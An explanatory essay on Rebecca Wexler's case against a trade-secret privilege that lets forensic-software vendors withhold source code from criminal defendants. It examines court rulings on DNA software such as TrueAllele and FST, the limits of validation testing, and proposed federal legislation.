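# Rebecca Wexler's case against a trade-secret privilege in criminal trials, and its extension to AI

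## How trade-secret claims keep evidence from criminal defendants

A trade-secret privilege is a rule of evidence that lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it in court, even when it is relevant to the case. In the United States, companies that sell software to police, prosecutors and courts have relied on this rule, or on similar arguments, to keep criminal defendants from examining how the software works. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argued that no such privilege should exist in criminal cases. Wexler would let judges protect the owner only with an order that limits who sees the secret and what they may do with it.

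A trade secret is business information that has value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Its protection lasts as long as the secrecy does, whereas a patent holder must publish the invention in exchange for a monopoly of limited length. Wexler expected makers of data-driven tools to rely increasingly on secrecy because a 2014 Supreme Court decision had made software harder to patent and a 2016 statute had let owners sue in federal court over stolen secrets.

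With software, the disputed secret is usually the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write to create a program. *The Missing Algorithm*, a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, distinguishes the code from the algorithm, the series of logical steps that the code carries out. A company can therefore publish its algorithm in a journal and still keep its code secret.

Defendants get evidence before trial through discovery, in which each side obtains material from the other. Prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to hand over evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to the case, including evidence held by people who worked on the prosecution's side. A software company may not count as one of them, in which case the defence needs a subpoena, a court-backed demand for evidence or testimony that can be served on outsiders to the case. The recipient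 can ask the judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena, and a privilege is one ground for doing so.

If the judge upholds the privilege, the defence sees none of the protected material. The alternative is a protective order, which lets the defence lawyers and their experts see the material but bars them from sharing it or using it outside the case. Wexler pointed out that courts already handle witnesses' medical records this way. Nonetheless, by the time of her article, at least 21 states had written a trade-secret privilege into their evidence rules, and courts in many others recognised some version of it.

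### Searches, trials and sentences

Disputes over software secrecy arise at several points in a criminal case. In 2013 Angel Ocasio, a defendant in federal court in Texas, subpoenaed the source code of the Child Protection System, an investigative program made by the company TLO, to show that the government's use of it had been an unlawful search. According to Wexler, the government argued that trade-secret interests should shield the program. The judge's order, which the law blog CYB3RCRIM3 (2013) quoted at length, dealt with a different privilege, for law-enforcement techniques. A TLO employee swore that the code ran to more than 4.7 million lines and that nobody could review it before trial. The judge replied that TLO could not presuppose what an inspection would find, and ordered the company to produce the code within days, under a protective order.

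Michael Robinson's case in Pennsylvania concerned software used to produce evidence of guilt. Prosecutors charged Robinson with a double homicide and at first sought the death penalty. A bandanna carried DNA from three or more people, and the county crime laboratory could not determine whose it was, according to Robinson's *Petition for Review of Feb 4 2016 Order*. The Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, using its program TrueAllele, reported that a match to Robinson was 5.7 billion times more probable than coincidence. In December 2015 the Court of Common Pleas of Allegheny County, in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Michael Robinson* (2015), refused to order production of TrueAllele's source code. The judge's reason, according to *Defense Attorneys Seek Access to DNA-Matching Software's Source Code* in Prison Legal News, was that the code was "not material to the defendant's ability to pursue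 a defense." Prosecutors withdrew the death-penalty notice just before trial, and in February 2017 the jury acquitted Robinson of all charges.

The best-known sentencing case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing among other things a high-risk score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that a sentence based on a score nobody could check violated due process. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed, reasoning that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, that the judge had seen no more than Loomis had, and that other factors independently supported the sentence. But it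 required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records.

Only Ocasio won access to the code. The Pennsylvania judge discussed materiality and the Wisconsin justices discussed due process, so we can learn little about the privilege itself from either case. A California case is more informative.

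### The DNA evidence against Martell Chubbs

In December 1977, police in Long Beach found a 17-year-old woman strangled in her apartment. More than thirty years later, a private laboratory, Sorenson Forensics, tested swabs kept from the autopsy. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), Sorenson found a mixture of a major sperm profile from an unidentified man, a minor sperm profile, and a partial profile of the victim. Police arrested Martell Chubbs in August 2012. Sorenson then matched him to the major profile and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would have it.

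In September 2013 the prosecution sent the victim's slide to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele is a probabilistic genotyping program, meaning that it estimates statistically whether a person's DNA is in a sample, often one that mixes several people's DNA. Comparing the sample with Chubbs's DNA, Cybergenetics reported a match 1.62 quintillion times as probable as a chance match with some unrelated Black person. (A quintillion is a 1 followed by 18 zeros.)

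Sorenson's figure is a frequency. It tells the jury how often a profile turns up in a population. The figure from Cybergenetics is a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same data:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the DNA data if an unrelated person did

The two measures are easy to convert for a clean sample from one person. A profile found in 1 person in 10,000, for example, gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000. So the change of measure alone cannot account for a gap of more than a hundred trillion times. Much of the gap presumably comes from how much of the data each method uses. Prison Legal News explained that conventional laboratories often set aside results below a reliability threshold, while TrueAllele uses every result, however weak.

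A DNA profile quickly becomes rarer as a laboratory gets clear readings from more places on the genome. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that one person in ten shares the suspect's DNA type at each place, and that the places are independent. Four clear readings would then give a profile found in 1 person in 10,000, and eighteen would give one found in 1 in a quintillion.

The readings from a mixture are not clear, so the result depends on how the software works. Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, described two steps to the court. The program infers which DNA types a contributor might have had and gives each a probability. Then it compares the probability it gave the suspect's type with how common that type is. If the program gives the same one-in-ten type a probability of 0.9, that place multiplies the likelihood ratio by 9; if it gives 0.5, by 5. Over eighteen places, a program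 that gave 0.9 each time would report about 150 quadrillion, and one that gave 0.5 would report about 4 trillion. Both numbers sound conclusive, but they differ by a factor of nearly 40,000, and the whole difference comes from the inference step.

Neither figure is the probability that Chubbs was guilty, or even that the DNA was his, since those probabilities also depend on the other evidence. The same TrueAllele run gave a likelihood ratio of 2.82 million for the victim's husband, whom Sorenson had excluded as the source of the major profile. The two results could both be right, because the sample held a second, minor sperm profile. But the husband's result shows how much more the program inferred from the slide than the first laboratory had.

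### From the subpoena to the reversal

Chubbs's lawyer, Angelyn Gates, argued that the DNA was the only evidence against him and that nobody could cross-examine Perlin properly without the source code. The defence asked for the code in November 2013 and moved to compel production in January 2014. Prosecutors passed the request to Cybergenetics, which refused. The company offered to run further tests on a limited set of data from the defence and to show defence experts how the system worked, but would not supply a working copy of the program. The defence did receive manuals, published articles, data discs and the company's case file.

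Because Cybergenetics was in Pittsburgh, Chubbs needed an out-of-state subpoena. The trial judge, Richard Romero, approved one, and in June 2014 a Pennsylvania court ordered Perlin to comply, leaving the trade-secret question to California. When Perlin did not appear, Romero issued an order for Perlin's arrest but did not put it into effect.

The trade-secret question depended on three sections of California's Evidence Code. Section 1060 gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to refuse disclosure, unless this would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*, current as of January 2025). In criminal cases, section 1061 lets the owner, or the prosecution on the owner's behalf, ask for a protective order. The order can limit access to the secret to the lawyers and their staff, and let the defendant view it only with counsel present or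 at counsel's offices. It can also require the judge's approval for any outside expert, and the judge must reject an expert who competes with the owner unless no other is available. Section 1062 lets the judge close the courtroom for the part of a hearing that would reveal the secret, if disclosure would probably cause the owner serious harm and no overriding public interest requires an open hearing.

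Romero followed these sections in order. In July 2014 Romero ruled that the code was unnecessary for deciding whether TrueAllele was scientifically accepted enough to be admissible, but that Chubbs's right to confront and cross-examine witnesses required it. Romero also found that withholding it would "work injustice" and that a protective order could safeguard Perlin's interests. On 26 August Perlin came to court with an encrypted copy. Romero offered to grant a protective order to minimise disclosure, but warned that some of the code would come out at trial. The prosecution proposed no terms and refused to hand over the code, and Romero excluded the TrueAllele results at the defence's request.

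Under the ruling, the prosecution could use the evidence only if it disclosed the secret. It asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the ruling, and the court did so in January 2015.

### The appeal court's test

Chubbs argued that in criminal cases sections 1061 and 1062 replace the power to refuse disclosure in section 1060, so an owner could get a protective order and a closed courtroom but could not withhold the secret. The text offers support for this reading, since section 1061's procedure "shall apply" whenever an owner asserts the privilege in a criminal proceeding. The California Court of Appeal thought the result senseless, because an owner would have to disclose even a secret that had no bearing on the case.

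The court took its test from a 1992 civil case, *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court*. The owner must first establish that the information is a trade secret, which nobody disputed here. The party seeking it must then make a "prima facie, particularized showing", one that is specific and sufficient on its face, that the information is relevant and necessary to a material part of the case. That party must also show that it is reasonable to conclude that the information is essential to a fair outcome. The owner has to explain the disadvantages of a protective order only after the other party has met these requirements.

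Chubbs failed at the middle step. Gates and a DNA expert, Allan Jamieson, had sworn that the code was essential, but the court thought neither had explained how they would use it or what it might reveal about the program's reliability. The court weighed their statements against Perlin's declaration that reading the code was no way to test the software. It even counted Gates's understanding of TrueAllele's methods against Chubbs, because it suggested that the defence could understand the program without the code.

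The court's worry about pointless disclosure is fair, but it does not by itself justify the *Bridgestone* test. California already required a defendant to show good cause, meaning specific facts that justify discovery, before subpoenaing an outsider's records, and the court cited that rule with approval. The *Bridgestone* test requires more. Because Chubbs did not meet it, the court did not have to decide whether a protective order would have kept the code safe.

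Romero had also relied on the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Court of Appeal followed *People v. Hammon*, a 1997 California Supreme Court decision that treated confrontation as a right exercised at trial. The *Hammon* court reasoned that before trial, a judge usually knows too little to weigh a defendant's need for cross-examination against the purpose of a privilege, and may release privileged material unnecessarily. The Court of Appeal therefore held that the right gave Chubbs no claim to the code at the discovery stage. It did not publish its opinion, so California's rules generally bar courts and parties from citing it as precedent.

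Chubbs pleaded no contest to second-degree murder and second-degree burglary on 18 March 2016, according to Prison Legal News, so the case never went to trial. According to the Long Beach Post's *Felon linked to 1977 murder of teen mother in Long Beach sentenced*, the sentence was seven years and eight months under the guidelines in force in 1977, and Chubbs gave up credit for all but 30 days of the time already spent in custody. Cybergenetics announced in *Martell Chubbs pleads no contest to second degree murder* (2016) that by this plea Chubbs had agreed "that the computer was right, and source code was not needed." A defendant who pleads no contest accepts a conviction without a trial, which establishes neither point. No jury weighed the TrueAllele figure, and no judge had to decide whether Chubbs could confront Perlin at trial without the code.

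## Wexler's argument against a privilege in criminal cases

The California Court of Appeal asked whether Martell Chubbs had shown enough need for TrueAllele's source code to overcome the owner's trade-secret privilege. Wexler argues that this privilege should not exist in criminal cases. She came to the subject through defence work in 2016–17, when, just out of Yale Law School, she worked for the Legal Aid Society's criminal defence practice and the research institute Data & Society. According to Data & Society's *Rebecca Wexler*, the evidence in her cases included DNA software and the ShotSpotter audio surveillance system. Wexler's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a post at Berkeley's law school from 2019, six months as a White House science policy adviser in 2023, and a planned move to Columbia Law School in 2025.

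### A privilege with a short history

Wexler's archival research raised doubts about the origins of the trade-secret privilege, which much of the literature she surveyed took for granted. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, who reviewed a draft for the online journal Jotwell in December 2017, reported Wexler's main finding that courts at first recognised no such privilege because they put the truth ahead of a witness's secrets. Judges later began to excuse witnesses from revealing trade secrets for a reason unrelated to the secrets' market value. They were worried about self-incrimination, since a witness who revealed a commercial secret in court might become liable for doing so.

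In the early twentieth century John Wigmore, the author of a treatise on evidence, argued for a trade-secret privilege in civil cases, and the judge Learned Hand argued against one. Members of the American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, split the same way while preparing a model code of evidence. The code eventually adopted Wigmore's view, perhaps partly because of industry lobbying, but only for civil litigation. But Wexler cited the evidence scholar Kenneth Graham Jr., who found that legal authorities around the middle of the century apparently still believed no such privilege existed. Judges had discretion to prevent undue disclosure, which is close to what Wexler wants them to have now.

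Samuelson dated the first state privilege for criminal cases to California in 1991, but the legislature had passed the measure the year before. Inman reported at the time in a Los Angeles Times column, *Industrial Spies Take Note*, that a Santa Clara County prosecutor named Kenneth Rosenblatt had proposed the bill to help convict people of stealing trade secrets. Defendants in those cases would subpoena thousands of documents containing the company's other secrets, and companies often preferred to drop the matter. The bill offered companies protective orders and closed courtrooms. Section 1061 of the California Evidence Code still reflects this purpose, since its rule against experts from competing businesses refers to the secret's owner as "the victim". In Chubbs's case, however, the victim was a murdered teenager, and the secret's owner was a company supplying evidence to the prosecution.

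The date is less certain than the purpose. California's legislature enacted its basic privilege, section 1060 of the Evidence Code, in 1965, and its wording does not limit it to civil cases, so a court could reasonably conclude that the privilege had always covered criminal trials. But Rosenblatt complained in 1990 that the state's criminal law gave trade secrets no protection, so at least one prosecutor who dealt with such cases did not read the privilege that way.

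According to Samuelson, no appellate court used the privilege to block a defendant's access to evidence until the Chubbs ruling in 2015, which has since influenced some courts elsewhere. A judge who upholds the privilege therefore needs a better reason than long tradition. The privilege may still be justified, because forensic software is also new, and a new kind of evidence might call for a new rule.

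### How the privilege harms defendants

Wexler expected trade-secret owners to claim the privilege more than they should, because an owner loses little by asserting it and a successful claim hides a program's defects as well as its valuable ideas. Wexler found vendors that refused subpoenas even when the defence had asked to see the material under seal and a protective order. One California defence lawyer, denied access on those terms, protested that they had never violated a court order in 30 years of practice.

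Wexler also wrote in *It's time to end the trade secret evidentiary privilege*, a 2021 essay for the Brookings Institution, that some vendors deny research licences to independent scientists who want to run validation studies, then tell judges that peer review supports their tools. Validation studies test a program on samples whose true answer is known.

The privilege also raises the burden on the defence. Under the test in the Chubbs ruling, the defence must show that the evidence is necessary without having seen it. An expert can list the kinds of mistake programmers make in similar software, but a sceptical judge can call the list speculation, and the expert cannot answer without the code.

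Some defendants have outside evidence that the software may be wrong. In a case in upstate New York, according to the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2019), two probabilistic genotyping programs analysed the same sample, and one found a match to the suspect while the other did not. A defendant with conflicting results can explain specifically why the code matters, but one whose sample went through only one program usually can't, even if that program has the same fault.

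In her Brookings essay, Wexler also argued against leaving error-finding to the scientific community, because later studies can correct a mistaken theory but can't give a wrongly convicted person back the years in prison. Another of her objections applies even if the software is accurate. In the 2018 article's conclusion, which Boing Boing (2018) reproduced, she wrote that a privilege would signal to the public that the government values owners of intellectual property above people whose life or liberty is at stake.

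### What owners would give up

Wexler argues that existing rules make a trade-secret privilege unnecessary in criminal cases. Even without one, defendants could not see whatever they asked for, because criminal discovery is narrow and judges can quash subpoenas that are vague or abusive. When a judge does order disclosure, protective orders, sealed filings and closed hearings can limit who learns the secret.

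The privilege matters most for code that is relevant but that the defence cannot yet prove it needs. If the code is irrelevant, a judge can refuse the request with or without a privilege. If the defendant can prove in advance that the code is essential, the defence has a good chance of getting it under a protective order, even under the Chubbs test. In the cases between these two, the privilege lets the owner keep the code from the defence entirely, whereas without it a few lawyers and experts would read the code under a court order. Abolition would expose owners to the risk that these readers disclose the code, so Wexler is right to call the privilege unnecessary only if protective orders prevent that.

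Wexler's own evidence that protective orders suffice was slight. After she posted a draft of her article in February 2017, Cybergenetics began to offer defence experts limited access to TrueAllele's code under such orders, and she cited this as support in the published version. The offer suggests that the company found some access tolerable. But Cybergenetics chose the terms, and a vendor might accept a short supervised inspection and still have good reason to fear a fuller one.

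### Cross-examination and theft

Roughly, trade-secret law forbids people to get a secret by improper means, or to use or reveal it in breach of a duty. A defence expert who reads source code under a court order, and obeys the order, does neither. The law does not entitle an owner to keep information from everyone. As Wexler wrote in the Brookings essay, "Cross-examination is not misappropriation." She concluded that the privilege gives owners more protection in criminal court than trade-secret law gives them elsewhere.

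The closest parallel she found is inevitable disclosure, a disputed doctrine that lets judges in some states forbid conduct, usually taking a job with a rival, because it would probably leak secrets. They can do so without direct evidence that anyone plans to misuse those secrets. The intellectual property blog Written Description (2017) summarised her objection that the privilege goes further, because courts uphold it without asking how likely a leak is in the case before them.

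Wexler also compared criminal cases with civil suits over stolen secrets, in which companies routinely disclose secrets under protective orders even though one side is accusing the other of theft. If a protective order is adequate for a competitor suspected of theft, it ought to be adequate for a public defender. The comparison is persuasive about the risk of secrets leaking, except in the prosecutions Rosenblatt had in mind, where the defendant may well be a competitor. It is a weaker argument for abolishing the privilege, because civil litigants face a trade-secret privilege too, and the test under which Chubbs lost came from a civil case. Taken alone, the comparison shows that defendants should get at least as much access as business rivals do.

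Wexler then relied on a difference in procedure to argue for abolishing the privilege in criminal cases. In the mid-twentieth century, the federal courts and most states adopted the same evidence rules for civil and criminal cases but kept separate rules for discovery. A civil party can usually demand a wide range of documents and question the other side's engineers under oath before trial, so it has other sources of information if a privilege protects the code. Most criminal defendants have far fewer, so the same privilege harms them more. Wexler inferred that evidence rules must differ between civil and criminal cases to produce consistent results.

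I expect a defender of the privilege would reply that the problem is narrow criminal discovery, which legislatures should widen. They may be right, but a future reform does not help a defendant tried under the present rules.

The privilege also does not fit the usual reason for having privileges, which is to protect a relationship. Clients and patients would hold things back if a court could later make their lawyers or doctors repeat them. Wigmore's four conditions, listed on a Harvard Wiki page on privileges, are that the communication is made in confidence, the relationship depends on that confidence, the community wants to foster the relationship, and disclosure would damage the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result. Source code fails the first condition because it is a product rather than a communication made in confidence. It is therefore a little odd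 that Wigmore supported a privilege for trade secrets.

A privilege can be justified without meeting these conditions, because some privileges, such as the one for law-enforcement techniques in Angel Ocasio's case, protect information for its own sake. A trade-secret privilege would need a comparable public benefit. The obvious argument for one is that companies invest more in forensic software when they can keep it secret. Wexler called that claim "tenuous at best" when the information is withheld from defendants who are unlikely to compete with the owner.

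### What judges can do without a new statute

Most of this argument concerns policy. If Wexler is right about the harm to defendants, the adequacy of protective orders and the purposes of trade-secret law, a criminal privilege is a bad rule, but judges may still have to apply it.

A federal judge who finds Wexler's reasons convincing can reject the privilege in criminal cases, at least where no higher court has decided otherwise. Congress left most questions of privilege to judges, and in *Trammel v. United States* the Supreme Court confirmed that federal courts may continue developing the law. It also rejected a defendant's attempt to keep a willing spouse from testifying. State judges can likewise reject the trade-secret privilege where courts created it. The history of the privilege matters most in these courts because it undercuts the idea that judges inherited a settled rule.

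It is less clear how many states that covers. Samuelson wrote that the privilege came from judge-made law in most states, while Written Description, reviewing the same article before publication, said that two-thirds had put it in their evidence codes. The published version counts at least 21, and each additional statute means one more state where judges have less discretion.

Where a statute creates the privilege, a judge has to work within its wording or find a constitutional reason to override it. California's exception for cases in which secrecy would "work injustice" gives judges some discretion. The trial judge in Chubbs's case relied on that exception, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. A constitutional claim can defeat a statute, but it depends on the defendant's right to a fair trial, and the history of the privilege and the aims of trade-secret law do little to support it. Such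 a claim would also tend to win access for one defendant at a time and leave the privilege in place for others.

Wexler wrote that controlling authority does not "generally" require courts to apply the privilege in criminal cases, which allows for exceptions. She addressed her proposal to legislatures as well as judges. By 2021 she could cite a New Jersey appellate court as the first in the country to reject such a privilege. Its judges objected to "shrouding the source code and related documents in a curtain of secrecy".

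### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

In September 2019, Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill to end the privilege. He reintroduced it with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania in April 2021 and again in February 2024. Wexler consulted on the 2021 version, as she disclosed when she endorsed it in the Brookings essay. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), she cited the bill's trade-secret provision as a model.

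The central sentence of the *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* would stop owners from using a trade-secret privilege to keep relevant evidence out of criminal cases in "the United States courts". Under the next paragraph, the ordinary federal rules of evidence and procedure would apply as if there were no such privilege. Judges could still refuse irrelevant requests and issue protective orders, so this part of the bill closely matches Wexler's proposal.

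Other parts of the bill go well beyond Wexler's argument. Whenever prosecutors used forensic software, the defendant would get a working copy and the source code, including earlier versions, along with a report of known bugs and how the developer had dealt with them. The defendant would not first have to show that the code is relevant. This departs from the 2018 article, which reassured owners partly by pointing to the limits on what defendants can demand. A legislator could therefore accept all of Wexler's argument and still vote against automatic access.

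The bill would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, set standards for forensic software and test individual programs. The tests would have to include incomplete and contaminated samples, and the agency would publish the results. Courts could admit a program's output only if the developer had submitted the program for testing and had not materially changed it since. Developers and users would have to waive legal claims against the defence for analysing or testing the software.

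Much of the proposed legislation may not reach the cases that prompted it. "The United States courts" ordinarily means the federal courts, and the 2019 version would have amended the Federal Rules of Evidence, which do not govern state trials. Chubbs, Michael Robinson and Eric Loomis were all defendants in state court. The 2024 bill's conditions for admitting software evidence apply in "any criminal case", which seems broader, but a state would probably contest Congress's power to write evidence rules for its courts. Those conditions might not have covered Loomis's case anyway, because they apply to software that analyses evidence, and a score predicting someone's future conduct may not count.

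Congress has passed none of the three bills. The 2021 bill never left committee. The 2024 bill went to the House Judiciary and Science committees and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. No later version appears to have replaced it.

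## The defence of secrecy, and what code reviews have shown

Without a statute, judges still decide case by case whether a defendant may see the code, and most have sided with the vendor. The fullest defence of secrecy comes from Mark Perlin of Cybergenetics and the prosecutors and judges who accepted his reasoning. They were answering defendants rather than Wexler, and Perlin made the argument several years before her article came out.

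In his 2014 declaration in the Chubbs case, which the California Court of Appeal summarised, Perlin argued that reading TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines of source code would yield no meaningful information. He thought it was better to test the program, and said that five validation studies had already appeared in peer-reviewed journals. He said Cybergenetics also disclosed its method and answered opposing experts' questions, but withheld the code because a rival could easily use it to copy the product. The company had spent 20 years and millions of dollars on TrueAllele, and charged crime laboratories a base fee of $60,000.

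This argument has considerable merit. A reviewer who finds an odd line of code still has to run the program to learn whether the line changes any answers, and reading the code can't replace checking that the program gets thousands of known mixtures right. Perlin later said, "Lawyers read, scientists test," as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

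### The rulings that accept it

In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania upheld the use of Perlin's testimony, although he put the probability of a chance match at 1 in 189 billion and two other experts had put it at 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 23 million. The judges reasoned that scientists can validate a program without its code. They added that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. That is true, but it is irrelevant when a defence expert reads the code under a court order.

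New York's highest court followed ten years later. In *People v Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore called it a legitimate concern that Perlin had co-authored most of TrueAllele's roughly 25 validation studies, but thought the results allayed it. Laboratories had run four of the studies independently, and the state police had tested DNA mixtures from up to four people. She also rejected the claim that the code was a witness, because nobody can cross-examine code and Perlin had testified.

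The most recent federal ruling, *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), concerns a gun that Pennsylvania police found in a bag with Anderson's ID. TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson's DNA on the gun. Judge Bove wrote for the Third Circuit that the defence had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with. He would not authorise "a fishing expedition" through the code as well. Cybergenetics, the vendor, reports in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that judges have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times after a challenge, and that all nine appellate decisions on its reliability have favoured the company, including one from Louisiana's Supreme Court.

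Most of these rulings address a narrower question than Wexler's, because the defendants in *Foley*, *Wakefield* and *Anderson* argued that a judge could not admit the results while the code stayed secret. The standard for admission is fairly low. Under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that governs expert evidence in federal courts, an expert's method must be reliable, but the expert need not be right. Bove wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device." A judge could therefore admit TrueAllele's figure and still order Cybergenetics to show the defence how the program produced it. DiFiore noted that Wakefield had never filed a motion showing a particular need for the code. A concurring judge, Jenny Rivera, thought the trial court should not have admitted the results without outside scrutiny of the code, but voted to affirm because the other evidence was overwhelming. She recommended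 protective orders for future cases. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) lists access on those terms as an open question in the state.

### How much can a test detect?

Suppose a program has a fault that affects one sample in 500, and a laboratory validates the program on 100 samples. Each sample has a 499 in 500 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(499 ÷ 500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

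The faulty program passes about 82% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the laboratory would need about 1,500 samples, unless it could guess which kinds of sample trigger the fault and test more of those.

Perlin could reply that the real studies are much bigger. He and Virginia's Department of Forensic Science compared 100 genotypes with 10,000 random reference profiles, according to the trial court's ruling in the same case, *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023). The false-positive rate across those million comparisons was 0.005%. But a fault may depend on the evidence sample, such as one with an unusual pattern of weak readings. The study could test for such a fault on at most 100 samples, however many profiles it compared with each.

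A second difficulty is checking the size of the likelihood ratio. The person who prepares a test mixture knows whose DNA is in it, but not what the ratio should be. A program that reports 4 trillion where a sound analysis would give 4 million has still identified the right person. One check is to count how often unrelated people score highly, because a sound program should give an unrelated person a ratio of a million or more at most about once in a million comparisons. A million comparisons can therefore roughly test a reported ratio of a million, but not one of 11.5 trillion.

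Perlin offered an error rate of 1 in 146 trillion for Anderson's result. Brann admitted the evidence but did not accept that number as an error rate for the method, because it described one result and came from the program whose accuracy was in dispute. On appeal, Bove repeated the number without that reservation.

Bove also relied on a comparison in which Cybergenetics ran five other programs on the gun data, and wrote that each gave a ratio "similar" to TrueAllele's. The figures, which Perlin published in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, run from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a roughly ten-billion-fold range. The results from two versions of likeLTD differ by a factor of more than a billion. All five programs did point to Anderson, and the two that Perlin considered most powerful came within a factor of five of TrueAllele. The comparison is good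 evidence that the match was not an artefact of TrueAllele, but much weaker evidence for the size of TrueAllele's ratio, because the support it gives depends on which program one trusts.

### What reviewers have found

The best-documented finding from a code review concerns the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner built and used. In *Testimony of Rebecca Wexler* (2024), Wexler told senators that the office had claimed a trade-secret privilege for years before a court ordered it to show the code to a defence expert. The expert found a function that discarded data from certain calculations without alerting the user. The office had added this function after the state's forensic science commission approved the program, and had not told the commission.

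So the program in use was no longer the one the commission had approved. Upturn, a technology-policy group, raised the same worry about TrueAllele in Corey Pickett's New Jersey case, arguing that the version in use was newer than every validation study the state had cited. At the Wakefield hearing, Perlin testified that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions and that the company had made no effort to preserve the early ones.

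People disagree about how much the FST function mattered. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division described the review as proof that FST was unreliable. John Buckleton, the creator of the rival program STRmix, and several colleagues called the function "minor and largely innocuous", in a passage that New Jersey prosecutors quoted and Forensic Magazine reprinted. A juror could not learn from either description how many likelihood ratios changed or by how much.

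The defence expert had found the function by reading the code. Buckleton's group added that testing had "rediscovered" it and that the code then confirmed it. The prosecutors took this as proof that tests find faults and code reviews don't, even though a code review had found the function first. Buckleton's group also said that normally a test reveals odd behaviour and then somebody looks in the code for the cause. A defence team without the code can test the software but can't take that second step.

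STRmix is a weaker example. The New Jersey judges wrote that analysts had found errors that produced misleading results after a forced disclosure of its code in 2015. Within two weeks, STRmix (2021) published a reply disputing how the opinion and the briefs it drew on described the program. In a later murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, prosecutors accused a defence expert of misciting a newspaper article to suggest that code review had exposed catastrophic errors in STRmix. The trial judge denied the defence's motion (Lemieux, 2025). The FST finding deserves more weight because even those who call the function harmless agree that it existed.

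### *Pickett* and the review of TrueAllele

Police arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City in April 2017. Some of the samples from the guns and a ski mask were too poor for conventional DNA analysis, but a program called TrueAllele linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask. The defence asked for its code during a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the program, and the trial judge refused the request.

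The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in February 2021. It reasoned that TrueAllele depends on computer science as well as genetics, so Pickett could ask whether the software correctly carries out the published method. The judges wrote that nobody independent had ever checked this. They also criticised earlier courts for relying on *Foley* without examining its reasoning. According to Criminal Legal News, they called the resulting line of cases a "house of cards".

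This is the New Jersey decision that Wexler cited in 2021, but its rule is more cautious than hers. A defendant must still show a "particularized need", and the judge weighs the expert support for the request, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order can safeguard the secret. The decision differs from the Chubbs ruling mostly in how much a defendant must show. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, explained how such software goes wrong and what a reviewer would look for, but did not have to predict what was wrong with TrueAllele. The New Jersey court also considered a protective order when deciding whether to grant access, whereas the California court never reached that question.

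Prosecutors asked for reconsideration within days. No findings from the court-ordered review appear to have become public, so *Pickett* is an important ruling about access but not evidence of a fault in TrueAllele.

In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal judge in western Pennsylvania let defence experts read TrueAllele's code under a protective order. They spent a week on it, according to Perlin. One of them later testified for Anderson but, as Bove pointed out, did not tie any specific problem in the code to the defence's claims. The defence relied instead on an industry average of six errors per thousand lines. That rate would mean about a thousand errors in TrueAllele, but it does not show whether any of them affects a result.

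The expert's silence is some evidence in TrueAllele's favour. It would be stronger evidence if the expert had received as much access as they wanted, and if the order in *Ellis* had not restricted what they could say in another case. Bove faulted Anderson for not asking the court to relax that order. Wexler's proposal shares the order's weakness, since an order that bars use of the material outside the case can also stop one defendant's expert from warning the next defendant.

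### Who runs the tests

If testing is the right way to judge the software, it matters who does it. Of the 42 validation studies the government presented in *Anderson*, eight had gone through peer review, and Perlin was an author of seven of those. Bove thought this mattered little because the reviewers were anonymous and independent. But journal reviewers usually read the paper without running the program, and those who reviewed the TrueAllele studies had no access to it.

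Wexler quoted three public bodies that wanted more independent scrutiny of such software. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that developers or law-enforcement agencies had carried out most of the studies. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called for studies by groups "with no stake in the outcome". The National Institute of Standards and Technology said in a 2021 draft that most published validation papers did not come with enough public data for an independent assessment. According to Bove, the final version, in December 2024, kept this concern but dropped a separate criticism about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures.

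In March 2021 a group of Berkeley academics, including Wexler, tried to buy a research licence for TrueAllele. The company replied that "Cybergenetics does not provide research licenses." It does offer a free trial and has let defence experts run the program in particular cases. Still, the refusal is hard to reconcile with Perlin's argument. A researcher with a licence could run thousands of mixtures through TrueAllele without seeing its code, so the need to protect the code does not explain the refusal.

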